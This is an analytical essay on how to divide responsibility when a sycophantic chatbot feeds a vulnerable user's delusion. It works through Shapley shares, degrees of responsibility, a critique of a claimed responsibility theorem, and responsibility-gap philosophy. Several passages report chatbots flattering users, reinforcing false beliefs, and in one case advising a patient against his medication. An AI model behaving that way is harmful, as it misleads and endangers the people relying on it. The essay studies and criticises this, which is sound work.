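Whether two causes interact at all can depend on how we measure it. Vulnerability makes harm four times as likely and the chatbot makes it twice as likely, so someone who thinks in ratios would expect both together to make it eight times as likely. If there had been 8 cases instead of 20, that person would have reported no interaction, while someone counting people would still have found 3 cases that neither cause accounts for by itself. With 20 cases, there is an interaction by either method. *Strengthening the Reporting of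 Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to reporting medical research, describes both methods and warns that neither points to a particular biological mechanism. Counting people is more useful here because the question is how many would have been spared.

### The same chatbot in different populations

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2013), in *Attributing effects to interactions*, show how to work out what proportion of one cause's total effect comes from its interaction with another. In the invented example, switching a whole population from the blunt chatbot to the sycophantic one adds 1 case per 10,000 among people who are not vulnerable and 16 among those who are. If a fraction v of the population is vulnerable, the total increase is

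1 + 15v.

When one person in a hundred is vulnerable, the increase is 1.15, and the interaction accounts for 13 per cent of it. When half are vulnerable, the increase is 8.5, and the interaction accounts for 88 per cent. The chatbot and each kind of user are the same in both populations. The share due to the interaction therefore describes a particular population at a particular time, and we can't apply it to another population or to a single case.

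Lewontin had a similar complaint about the usual statistical method for dividing up causes, the analysis of variance. It measures how much of the variation in an outcome goes with variation in each cause, so a cause that doesn't vary seems to have no effect. If everybody uses the sycophantic chatbot, the difference between 2 cases and 20 is entirely due to vulnerability, and a statistician would attribute none of it to the chatbot. Yet replacing the chatbot would still cut the number of vulnerable people harmed from 20 to 4. Similarly, in Lewontin's own field, genetics, a trait can be changed even if differences in it are entirely genetic. Doctors can treat some inherited disorders of metabolism, for example.

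A company makes the same mistake if it argues that millions of people use its chatbot safely, so the problem must be the few who don't. Millions may well use it safely, and differences between users can explain why only some were harmed. But this doesn't show that a different chatbot would have harmed just as many people.

### Sharing out the interaction

For the shares to add up to 19, we have to decide who gets the 15. The best-known rule comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group gains by working together. To apply it, we introduce the causes one at a time, note how much each adds, and average each cause's contributions over every possible order.

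| Order | Added by vulnerability | Added by the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability first | 3 | 16 |
| Chatbot first | 18 | 1 |
| Average | 10.5 | 8.5 |

The rule assigns 55 per cent of the excess to vulnerability and 45 per cent to the chatbot. These shares add up to 100 per cent only because the rule assigns half of the interaction, 7.5 cases, to each cause. An equal split is reasonable if we know nothing else about the two causes, but here we know that a company designed and sold the chatbot and that people mostly did not choose to be vulnerable. Those facts might justify dividing the interaction unequally, but we would have to argue for that on moral grounds, because the table gives no reason to prefer one split to another.

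The shares also depend on how finely we describe each side. Suppose the user's vulnerability has an effect only when lack of sleep and isolation occur together, and we list those as two causes. Shapley's rule then divides the 15 cases three ways, and the chatbot's share drops from 8.5 to 6. Or suppose the flattery required both a developer's training and a deployer's hidden instructions, and we list those separately instead. The share for the user's vulnerability then falls from 10.5 to 8. The events are the same in each case, so a company could reduce its share just by listing its customer's troubles separately.

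### When one cause produces the other

So far the example has treated vulnerability and sycophancy as independent. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen point out that a different breakdown is needed when one cause affects the other, as normally happens in a feedback loop. Here, the chatbot may be adding to the surveyor's vulnerability by keeping the surveyor awake.

Take 10,000 people who are not vulnerable and give them the sycophantic chatbot. Suppose it keeps 1,000 of them up so late, and so cut off from other people, that they become vulnerable. Using the rates in the table, we would expect 1.8 cases among the 9,000 who are still well and 2 among the 1,000 who aren't, or 3.8 in all. With the blunt chatbot there would have been 1. Of the extra 2.8 cases,

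- 1 comes from the chatbot acting alone;
- 0.3 comes from the vulnerability it produced, acting alone;
- 1.5 comes from the interaction between the chatbot and that vulnerability.

Replacing the chatbot would eliminate all 2.8. But an investigator who first met the 1,000 exhausted people after the damage was done would probably record them as vulnerable users. Applying Shapley's rule would then attribute more than half of their extra risk to a condition that the chatbot had created.

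The person can also influence the AI. Ms A, the patient who looked for an AI version of her dead brother, told ChatGPT to use "magical realism energy", and some of what it then wrote was a response to that instruction. In a long spiral, each influences the other repeatedly. A single percentage of responsibility for the whole month would hide the order of events, which we most need to know to judge anyone's conduct.

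### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that applies to single events and does not try to make shares add up. They ask how close a cause came to being decisive. Let k be the smallest number of other facts we would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause. Its degree of responsibility is then

1 / (k + 1).

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote was decisive, but if five of the other voters had switched sides, each remaining vote for the candidate would have been. The number of votes that would have to change, k, is therefore 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1.

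In the surveyor's case, removing either his contribution or the chatbot's would have prevented the harm with nothing else changed, so k is 0 for both and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. In the earlier example, the patient misremembered his dose and got the same wrong figure from a chatbot, and either error would have been enough to cause the harm. We would have to correct one error before the harm depended on the other, so each has a degree of 1/2.

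This makes sense as a measure of how much the harm depended on each cause, but it would be an odd measure of blame, because the patient was no less careless for having asked a chatbot that also got the answer wrong. Chockler and Halpern say that their definition leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter morally. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility, but people can be wrong about that.

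The result also depends on what we treat as a single cause. Chockler and Halpern define their measure only for chains of causes that never loop back, so to apply it to a conversation we have to treat each message as a separate event. Suppose the chatbot sent 38 flattering replies, and 30 would have been enough to make the surveyor resign. We would have to remove eight others before any particular reply became decisive, so each reply has a degree of responsibility of 1/9. If we treat all the chatbot's replies as one cause, that cause has a degree of 1. The company chose the model, not the individual replies, so it is better to treat the replies as one cause when judging the company.

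*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses a refinement that accounts for what is normal or typical, because this affects what people will call a cause. Here it is hard to say which cause was abnormal. Going without sleep for a week is unusual. Flattery is common in chatbots, but we would think it abnormal in a human adviser. Someone who compares the chatbot with other chatbots will tend to call the surveyor's exhaustion the cause, while someone who compares it with a good adviser will tend to choose the flattery.

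Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, averaged over the situations he thought possible before acting. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The man with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But if each thinks he is as likely as the rest to have it, each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

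They add that a court may care more about what someone ought to have known than about what they knew. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure has no blame based on what he knew, but a good deal if any competent doctor would have looked it up. This standard suits the surveyor's case well. When he sent his first message, he had no reason to expect that he would lose his job, so his degree of blame for that message was close to zero. What the company ought to have known depends on when it released the model, since a developer that had read OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update could hardly have been surprised by sycophancy.

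### Responsibility is not a pie

Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility can add up to more or less than 1. Readers who see this as a defect are assuming that each harm comes with a fixed amount of responsibility, so that a larger share for one party must leave a smaller share for the other. Philosophers call this mistake the pie fallacy.

The argument against treating responsibility as a pie is that a person's responsibility for an outcome depends on his own relation to it: how much his actions contributed, how far he controlled them, and what he could have foreseen. Suppose a leaked memo shows that the company had known for months that its chatbot fed delusions. The company now looks much worse, but the surveyor still did what we already thought he did, with the same knowledge and the same lack of sleep, so we have no reason to think better or worse of him.

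The surveyor's bad evidence and exhaustion excuse him, whoever or whatever caused them, so his excuse doesn't depend on the company being to blame. Suppose he had checked his pattern with a spreadsheet instead of the chatbot, and a freak hardware fault had made it confirm the pattern every time. We would excuse his belief to about the same extent, although nobody else could take on his share of the blame.

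One party's conduct can still affect another's responsibility by changing the facts it depends on. If the chatbot's replies weakened the surveyor's judgement, they made him less responsible for resigning and may also have made the company more responsible. His responsibility would then fall as the company's rose, as if the two were dividing a fixed total, but only because the same replies affected both.

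People who deny that responsibility is divided into shares can still disagree about how much each party has. Suppose two people poison a man's tea without knowing of each other. One might hold both fully responsible if each adds a fatal dose, since either dose was enough to kill, but only partly responsible if each adds half a fatal dose, since each only partly caused the death. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the opposite results, 1/2 each for the full doses and 1 each for the half doses, because only in the second case could either person have saved the man by holding back. The two views differ on whether it matters more that an act was sufficient for the harm or that it was necessary. A joint failure resembles the half-dose case, so the surveyor and the company are each partly responsible on the first view and fully responsible on the second. Neither view requires their degrees of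 responsibility to add up to 1.

Money is different because the surveyor lost a definite sum, and the payments must add up to that sum if he is to be compensated exactly once. Courts therefore need a rule for dividing the loss, and they have several. But a court can order a company to pay 60 per cent of a loss without having discovered that the company bears 60 per cent of the blame.

### A theorem about missing responsibility

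Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) argue in *The Accountability Horizon* that responsibility cannot be fully divided among individuals in some feedback loops between people and AI systems. They present this as a mathematical result, the Accountability Incompleteness Theorem, and say that auditing and transparency cannot overcome this limit unless they make the AI systems less autonomous. The theorem concerns systems in which every party, human or artificial, may receive a share of responsibility between 0 and 1, and it uses four axioms for a legitimate division.

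| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Only a party whose action affected the outcome may receive a share |
| Foreseeability Bound | No party's share may exceed the probability it gave the outcome when it acted |
| Non-Vacuity | At least one party's share must reach some minimum |
| Completeness | The shares must add up to exactly 1 |

The theorem also requires a measure of the AI system's autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the probability that the system does something outside what its human supervisor would approve by the fraction of the information in the system's beliefs that the supervisor lacks. If a system goes beyond what its supervisor would approve 87.5 per cent of the time, and the supervisor lacks 80 per cent of the information in the system's beliefs, its autonomy is 0.875 × 0.8, or 0.7.

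Now take a loop of n parties that includes at least one person and one AI system, and let a be the lowest autonomy of any AI system in it. The proof begins with an outcome that only members of the loop can affect. By Attributability, nobody outside the loop may receive a share. Tibebu and Shemtaga then argue that no member can predict the outcome with a probability above 1 − a, because every prediction has to pass through the behaviour of a partly opaque machine. By the Foreseeability Bound, each member's share is therefore at most 1 − a, and all the shares together are at most n(1 − a). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if

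n(1 − a) < 1, or equivalently a > 1 − 1/n.

Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the Accountability Horizon. It is 0.5 for a loop of two parties and about 0.67 for a loop of three. If the surveyor's chatbot had an autonomy of 0.7, he and the chatbot could each bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, and nobody would bear the remaining 0.4. The contradiction does not depend on Non-Vacuity, as they acknowledge.

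Tibebu and Shemtaga apply the theorem to several invented systems. In a hospital where a doctor and two AI systems form a loop, the lowest autonomy is 0.175, so all the responsibility can be assigned. A group of trading programs scores 0.621, just under its threshold, and a more independent version scores 0.7, which leaves a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. They also generated 3,000 random systems and found a shortfall in every one above the threshold and in none below it. This result was almost guaranteed, because they calculated the shortfall with the formula from the proof. They describe the test as a check of the model's internal consistency, not as evidence about real systems.

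If they are right, we have to give something up. We could limit the autonomy of AI systems, assign responsibility to people who did not cause or foresee the harm, or accept that part of the responsibility belongs to nobody, which would be a quantified responsibility gap. Tibebu and Shemtaga also suggest assigning responsibility to groups instead of individuals, perhaps with a version of Shapley's rule.

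### Does the theorem hold?

Completeness, the requirement that shares of responsibility add up to 1, assumes that there is a fixed total to divide. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend it by saying that a system that leaves responsibility unassigned has a void in it, and they appeal to the old legal principle that somebody must answer for every actionable harm. That principle requires at least one answerable party, which is much weaker than Completeness. If two people can both be fully responsible for the same death, responsibility has no fixed total. Completeness is more plausible for compensation, since the payments have to cover the loss, but in that case the Foreseeability Bound looks wrong.

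That bound treats a share of responsibility and a probability as the same kind of quantity. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins it, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The stranger dies. The man knew the chance of this was one in six, so under the Foreseeability Bound he can bear at most a sixth of the responsibility. Nobody else did anything, so at least five sixths belong to no one. This verdict is plainly wrong, and the case involves no AI system and no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that responsibility can always be fully assigned where there is no loop, but their argument assumes that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least 1, and in the revolver case they add up to one sixth.

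Most harms from chatbots are far less likely than one in six. In the invented table, a vulnerable user of the sycophantic chatbot has a 0.2 per cent chance of serious harm. Even if the surveyor and the chatbot both knew that figure exactly, their shares could total at most 0.4 per cent. Almost all the responsibility would be missing, for a reason unrelated to the chatbot's autonomy.

Tibebu and Shemtaga support the bound with a theory of compensation under which a defendant pays in proportion to the probability that he caused the harm. But that theory uses the probability that he caused a harm that has already happened, while the bound uses the probability, beforehand, that the harm would happen. They also cite the principle that "ought implies can", which may excuse someone who could not have foreseen a harm at all. It does not follow that someone who foresaw a one-in-six risk has only a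 sixth of the responsibility when the harm happens.

The upper limit on the company's share also depends on how we describe the outcome. With a million vulnerable users, the table's figures predict about 2,000 cases of serious harm. The company could then be almost certain that somebody would be ruined, while seeing a negligible chance that it would be this particular surveyor. The theorem allows outcomes to be grouped into types, so the limit could be close to 0 or close to 1, depending on the grouping.

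### Knowing little about a likely outcome

Tibebu and Shemtaga's step from opacity to prediction has a mathematical problem. They limit how much information a member of the loop has about the outcome, and from this they infer a limit on the probability he can give it. But a person with no special information can still give a high probability to something that usually happens. Someone who hasn't seen a forecast for the Sahara can be 95 per cent confident that it won't rain there tomorrow.

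Suppose a harm follows nine times in ten once a conversation reaches a certain point. With an autonomy of 0.7, the proof limits each member's prediction to 0.3, but each could predict the harm with a probability of 0.9 just by knowing how such conversations usually end. Two shares of up to 0.9 can total 1. An inequality in the paper's appendix limits a supervisor's prediction to the outcome's ordinary probability plus an amount that depends on his information. The final bound omits the ordinary probability without explanation. If we put it back, autonomy no longer guarantees that the shares total less than 1. There may be no shortfall when the harm is likely, and when it is unlikely, the shortfall comes mostly from its low probability.

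The proof has a further difficulty with a loop of one person and one chatbot. The surveyor has to predict an opaque machine, but the chatbot has to predict the surveyor. Tibebu and Shemtaga's appendix says that AI systems face the same limit because they cannot predict the autonomous parts of other members' behaviour, but the paper defines autonomy only for artificial agents, and the only other member here is human. So even if the rest of the proof were sound, it would limit the surveyor's share to 0.3 and place no limit on the chatbot's. The shares could then add up to 1 if the chatbot were given the other 0.7, though few people would regard that as holding anyone responsible.

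### Where is the developer?

The proof considers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect. Tibebu and Shemtaga include this condition in their definition of a "cycle-emergent outcome", then argue that every loop of people and AI systems has one. They reason that an outsider's action doesn't change the rules by which the members of the loop behave.

A developer can change the rules by which a member of the loop responds, as OpenAI did when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. An outsider can also affect the loop without changing anybody's rules, by giving its members something to react to. If the surveyor's wife had shown him a counterexample on the second night, the rest of the conversation might have gone differently. Once we include the company as a party whose choices affected the outcome, the surveyor's ruin no longer fits the definition, and the company can have a share under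 Attributability, which might be the missing 0.4. In the case of a chatbot, the theorem could show at most that the user and the program cannot carry all the responsibility between them, which few people would dispute.

### Damped and runaway loops

Tibebu and Shemtaga assume the feedback is damped, meaning each trip round the loop has a smaller effect than the last. Suppose a compliment raises the surveyor's confidence by 10 points, his more confident message draws a reply that raises it by another 5, and the next reply adds 2.5. The increases shrink towards zero, and his confidence settles 20 points higher. If each increase is a fraction g of the one before, the total is the original effect multiplied by 1/(1 − g). Here g is 0.5, so the multiplier is 2.

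If g is 1 or more, the formula no longer works. Increases of 10, 12 and 14.4 points, for example, keep growing until something stops them, such as the surveyor becoming completely certain. Tibebu and Shemtaga say their framework does not cover such loops, yet runaway spirals like these make people worry about chatbots. Their assumption also guarantees that the loop has only one resting point, whereas one of the mathematical models of delusional spirals described earlier has two stable states of opinion, one of them delusional. Nobody has measured g in real conversations, and many may well be damped.

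Its measure of autonomy also fits them badly. A chatbot scores high if it often does things its human supervisor would not approve, and if its beliefs differ from his in ways he can't predict. If the surveyor is the supervisor, a sycophantic chatbot scores close to 0, far below the threshold of 0.5, because it tells him what he wants to hear and bases its beliefs on his messages. Under the theorem, his case would therefore involve no shortage of responsibility, and the more closely the chatbot echoed him, the further the case would be from a shortage.

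## Who is morally responsible?

Some of the responsibility for the surveyor's ruin could be missing simply because nobody involved meets the conditions for blame, although Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem doesn't show that any must be missing. To blame a person for a harm he caused, most philosophers also require that he meet what Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, calls the control condition and the epistemic condition. He must in some sense have controlled whether the harm happened, and he must have known, or at least should have known, that it might result from his actions.

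### Knowledge and control

On the day he resigned, the surveyor was in control by some accounts and not by others. If control means intending the outcome, he intended to leave his job but not to end up poor. Harry Frankfurt thought that people are responsible for what they do when they want to do it and also want to be the sort of person who acts on that desire. By this standard the surveyor was fully in control, since he was proud to be someone who would give up his salary to protect the world's encryption. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold instead that an action must come from the person's own way of making decisions, which must respond to moral reasons. The surveyor probably fails this test, because when the mathematician gave him an excellent reason to change course, he inferred that somebody had bribed the mathematician.

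Fischer and Ravizza's account seems the best of these for cases of delusion. Frankfurt's account implies that a man would be more in control the more completely he embraced his delusion, which is hard to believe.

The surveyor didn't know that his theory was false, so we also have to ask whether he should have known. Goetze describes a dispute about this between Michael Zimmerman and George Sher. Zimmerman thinks a person is to blame for his ignorance only if he brought it on himself by doing something he knew to be wrong. Staying up late to think about prime numbers isn't wrong, so Zimmerman would probably excuse the surveyor, unless the surveyor had, for example, promised his wife to see a doctor and then lied about going. Sher thinks a person can be to blame if his ignorance comes from the beliefs, desires and dispositions that make him who he is. Sher could blame a vain man who never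 lets anybody check his work, even if the man has never noticed his vanity.

A feedback loop makes Sher's test hard to apply. Perhaps the surveyor was always a little vain but normally kept his vanity in check, until forty flattering replies made it much worse. The vanity was his, but he did not become that vain by himself.

The developer's staff were in nearly the opposite position. They were rested, well informed and able to discuss their decisions with colleagues, but they didn't know the surveyor existed and didn't choose the words of any reply. They controlled the training, the hidden instructions and the release, all of which came before he typed anything.

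### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would create more and more cases in which it is unjust to hold anyone responsible, because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in Oimann and Tollon, *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*). He called this the responsibility gap. He thought society would have to either stop using such machines or stop holding people responsible for what the machines do.

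Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think this treats several problems as one. The table lists the four gaps they distinguish, each with an example from the surveyor's case or a similar one.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom it would be fair to blame | The staff couldn't predict the replies, and the surveyor couldn't judge them |
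| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions and reasons to one another | No engineer can tell his wife why the model called this idea original |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A government agency lets a private company's software sort its mail, and nobody there can say why it passed his letter on |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | A manager sincerely believes that pleasing users is the whole of her job |

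Active responsibility concerns what people should do before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish people who don't recognise a duty from people who recognise it but lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. A gap in active responsibility seems to have contributed to the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI's staff recognised the problem of sycophancy but had no test for it that could stop a release.

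Other philosophers doubt that there is a gap in blame. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates one. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is less categorical and asks when exactly a gap is supposed to occur. Königs imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate its risks, and it injures bystanders. She couldn't have predicted what it would do, but she is plainly responsible because she was careless. So a gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. Königs then asks what conduct would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine did the damage but blameless if an autonomous one did, and finds no clear answer in the literature.

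A company that now releases a chatbot without testing it for sycophancy resembles the careless engineer, so there is no responsibility gap. A better candidate for a gap is a company that released one of the first chatbots after taking every precaution experts then recommended. If one of its users spiralled, perhaps nobody was to blame. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, would accept this, just as we accept that nobody is culpable when a bridge collapses although its builders took all reasonable care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that we know what reasonable care is for bridges, whereas for AI that is in dispute. This is a good answer for AI in general, but the dispute over sycophancy has narrowed considerably since April 2025, when OpenAI learned publicly that developers should test for it before release.

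Part of this disagreement is much older than AI. Oimann and Tollon distinguish philosophers who think a person's capacities determine whether he is responsible from those who follow Peter Strawson and think our practices, such as resentment and forgiveness, determine it. Among the writers they examined, only those who start from capacities believed in the gap. If capacities determine responsibility, the surveyor's wife could be furious with the company and be mistaken. On Strawson's view, fury like hers helps to make the company responsible if it is fitting, and philosophers then have to explain what makes it fitting.

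### Does feedback create a new gap?

In March 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found the company extremely careless, but the courts found no individual whose fault was serious enough to justify a penalty in proportion to the deaths. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap in AI is either this problem or the question of whether a group itself can be responsible.

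Much of the surveyor's case fits that description. One team at the company chose the training data, another decided how much weight to give users' ratings, and managers approved the release, so each can blame the others. But the surveyor's judgement also got worse as the conversation went on, so the person best placed to stop the harm became less able to do so as the danger grew. Involving more people would not by itself have that effect.

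Swindlers and cult leaders wore down people's judgement before chatbots did, and we blame them for it. When a chatbot does it, nobody fills the swindler's role. The model took part in the conversation but is not a fitting target of blame, and the company influenced how the model would tend to behave but was not involved in the conversation.

Somebody may still be to blame. Matthias was worried about machines that people cannot predict, but a flattering chatbot is predictable in the way that matters here. Nobody at the company could have foreseen a letter to a government agency about prime numbers, but anyone who knew how the model behaved could have expected it to agree with the surveyor. Feedback excuses the surveyor's last decisions more than his first ones, and it hardly excuses the company at all. So we have to look at what each of them did earlier.

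### What the user chose while he was able to

The best case for holding chatbot users responsible uses the same reasoning we apply to drunk drivers. Even if a driver was too drunk to steer, we hold him at fault because he was sober when he started drinking with his car keys in his pocket.

In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, the philosopher Dina Babushkina argues that people who let an AI system do part of their thinking still have to evaluate their reasons for believing its output. Unlike someone held at gunpoint or caught in a hurricane, the user remains free and can look for the information she needs. She may therefore be to blame if her own judgement decays, unless somebody has intentionally deceived or forced her. Babushkina also separates a decision from the action that follows it, because a person can still change her mind before she acts. In the surveyor's case, deciding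 one night to give up his job harmed nobody. He could have slept on it, or shown the pattern to a colleague, before he handed in his notice and put his family's income at risk.

Tracing is limited, though, by what a person could have foreseen. Everyone knows that alcohol impairs driving, but hardly anyone expects to lose his job after asking about prime numbers. The surveyor had also barely slept for a week when he sent his first message, so the relevant choices may date from that week, and people lose sleep for many reasons. Shah and Morrin's patient could have foreseen that his drugs might cause a few frightening days, perhaps even psychosis, but surely not that a week later a chatbot would advise him against taking his medicine. Tracing therefore makes him more responsible for his illness than for refusing treatment.

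The argument is stronger when a person has already been through a spiral. Before her relapse, Ms A knew that she had gone into hospital after a sleepless night using ChatGPT, though it isn't clear that ChatGPT contributed much to the relapse.

In one of Babushkina's examples, someone has to decide whether to adopt an animal she can't see, and her only information comes from a program that tells dogs from wolves. The program has a high reported success rate, but she has no way of knowing that it identifies wolves by the snow in the background. She can't have a duty to discover this, though she may have a duty not to bring the animal home to her family on that evidence alone. Similarly, the surveyor could not see that the chatbot's praise depended more on his enthusiasm than on his mathematics, and even a perfectly rational user can grow more and more confident in a false belief if he mistakes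 flattery for honest reporting. We can more reasonably criticise the surveyor for staking his savings on the chatbot's opinion than for believing it.

### What the developer could foresee

The developer can truthfully plead that it had no means of knowing that this particular man would resign. With enough users, that is a poor excuse. If each user has a small probability p of coming to serious harm, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of N users does is

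1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose each user has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmed. With a thousand users, the chance that anyone is harmed is 0.1 per cent. With a million users it is 63 per cent, and with ten million it is above 99.99 per cent. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so at this invented rate the company should have expected about 500 cases. It couldn't defend itself by saying that it didn't know which users would be harmed, just as a man who drops bricks from a roof into a crowded street can't defend himself by saying that he didn't know whom he would hit.

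This kind of harm was also foreseeable. Pierre and colleagues point out that the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard raised the possibility in 2023 that chatbots could generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. That was well over a year before the update.

Foreseeing harm isn't enough for blame, however. Every ladder manufacturer knows that some of its customers will fall. To blame the manufacturer, we have to show that it could reasonably have prevented some of the falls. In the invented example used earlier, 20 in 10,000 vulnerable people came to harm with a sycophantic chatbot and 4 with a blunt one. The company would have to justify the 16 additional cases, and could do so only if the flattery brought some benefit that outweighed them. It wouldn't have to justify the remaining 4 unless it could have made the blunt chatbot safer too.

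The developer is also the only party that can make a chatbot less flattering for all its users. It decides whether to train on users' approval, how much weight to give that approval, what the hidden instructions contain and which tests a model must pass. A user can ask the chatbot to be more critical, but that affects only his own use of it.

Howard (2024), in *The Ethics of Social Media*, argues that platforms have a related duty not to enable new wrongs by amplifying speech that is innocuous in itself but becomes harmful when amplified. The surveyor's first message was also innocuous and became dangerous through amplification. The analogy isn't exact, because a platform shows a message to other people, whereas the chatbot returned the idea in a stronger form to the man who had thought of it. If anything, the company's part is larger than a platform's, because its own model wrote the replies,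 while a platform passes on what its users write.

### Better-informed users or safer products?

Psychiatrists have argued about this division of duties in *Innovations in Clinical Neuroscience*, the journal that published Ms A's case. In their report, Pierre and colleagues suggested two possible risk factors on the user's side: immersion in chatbot conversations while neglecting human company, and "deification", or regarding the chatbot as a superhuman intelligence. They proposed studying whether people could protect themselves by restoring their sleep, taking breaks from chatbots and learning more about AI. They also called for regulation and safer products.

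Amandeep Jutla, the neuropsychiatrist who had commented on the case for Live Science, replied in a letter in 2026. Jutla worried that talk of "AI literacy" shifts responsibility from companies to their customers, and saw deification as the predictable result of how companies design and market chatbots. The companies give the program a conversational interface, which people have treated as a mind since the 1960s even when they knew it wasn't one, and choose logos that look faintly mystical. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared ChatGPT to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything". Jutla compared this to commercial gambling, where the industry steered research and policy towards individual problem gamblers and away from its own practices, which encourage the gambling.

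Jutla regards such statements about AI's abilities as hyperbole, but the argument holds even if they are accurate. A model can be excellent at number theory and still praise bad number theory if its training rewarded praise. The better the model is at mathematics, the more reasonable it was for the surveyor to believe it.

Jutla's main evidence that education is not enough is Ms A, who had worked extensively with language models and understood them well. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because she had never worked with chatbots, as Pierre and colleagues had noted, and she hadn't slept. Her case suggests that technical knowledge does not reliably protect an exhausted person. Teaching people about flattery may still help. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them spiralled much less often, though still sometimes.

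Joseph Pierre, responding for this report, agreed with most of this. Pierre wanted both users' habits and products to change, and thought tobacco and guns were also relevant comparisons, because consumers and manufacturers should share responsibility for preventing harm from these products. But Pierre added that those industries had often made their products safer only after regulation and lawsuits. Users' anger at the less flattering GPT-5 suggested that the flattery that endangers some people also makes chatbots popular, so Pierre did not expect companies to choose safer, less profitable products on their own.

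The two psychiatrists therefore disagree mainly about emphasis. The surveyor's duty to sleep doesn't reduce the company's duty to test its model, but emphasis still matters because research money and public attention are limited. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) make a similar complaint about people who scold individuals for using AI, and compare them with critics who called the climate activist Greta Thunberg a hypocrite for using plastic bottles. A campaign to educate users could give sound advice and still benefit a company if it replaced a campaign to change the product.

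### Correction and repair without fault

Even if the company took every reasonable precaution and the surveyor fell ill through no fault of his own, his savings are still gone and his wife wants to know what happened.

Noh (2025) treats responsibility in such cases as a duty to correct that is shared across the network. This suits a joint failure because a loop can be broken at many points, and nobody has to find the culprit first. The company can reduce the flattery, a doctor can ask to see the conversation, and the surveyor can agree to put his phone away at night. But when everybody has a duty, each person may wait for somebody else to act, so each needs specific tasks based on what they can change. The chatbot would have no duty of its own, though its developer would have a duty to correct it.

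Goetze offers a different reason why blameless people might owe something. At a family dinner, a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents didn't do it, but we expect them to apologise, check for burns and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger might, we would think they had failed to understand what being a parent involves. Goetze explains this by moral entanglement. The parents did so much to shape how the child behaves that it is unclear where their agency ends and the child's begins, which gives them reason to take on some of the duties a guilty person would have.

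On this account, the people who build an AI system are entangled with it because they choose its training data, decide which behaviour to reward, and judge when training is finished. When the system harms someone, they owe an apology, an explanation, whatever help they can give, and changes to prevent it from happening again, whether or not they are to blame. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener uses the idea of "strict moral answerability" to reach a similar conclusion, and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap in responsibility.

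Goetze's account works less well for companies than for parents. Goetze holds that the duty is stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity, as parenthood usually is. But then an engineer who cares nothing about his job would owe the surveyor less than a colleague who takes pride in it would, which seems wrong. It would be better to base the duty on what the company controlled and earned. Königs's notion of moral liability for damages, a duty to compensate that is distinct from blame, could support such a duty without appealing to identity.

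A company might also accept responsibility by announcing that it does. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether such a speech act could be enough. OpenAI came close to one when it wrote that interpreting users' feedback correctly was its responsibility. An announcement would tell the surveyor whom to write to, but without an explanation or money it would do little else for him. A careless company might also apologise as if it had merely been unlucky. Repair without fault is only appropriate when the company was not at fault, so someone has to check that first.

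Users can owe repair too. When the surveyor recovers, he will have reason to explain himself to his wife, even if she has no reason to blame him. Shah and Morrin's patient arguably did something similar when he gave his doctors the transcript and wrote an account of his illness for others to learn from.

### Three versions of the surveyor

These proposals give different results if we change the surveyor's circumstances. In one version he is healthy and well rested, but he works alone, has nobody to ask, and resigns after a month of flattery. In another he is ill, and his messages would make this obvious to anyone who read them. For nine nights he writes at four in the morning that he hasn't slept, that his thoughts are racing and that strangers are watching his house. In the last version, he is well when he turns off the chatbot's warnings about long conversations and doubtful claims because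 they keep interrupting a thriller he is writing, and he falls ill two months later.

| | Healthy | Visibly ill | Warnings turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's earlier choices | Count heavily, since he could have checked before resigning | Count for little, unless he ignored signs while still well | Count for something, but he chose the setting for a different purpose |
| The developer's foresight | Counts if the flattery was avoidable | Counts most, since the signs were in the messages | Still counts for the flattery, less for the missing warnings |
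| A shared duty to correct | The company reduces flattery, and he finds somebody to check his work | The company, his doctor and his family all have something to do | The company could make the setting expire |
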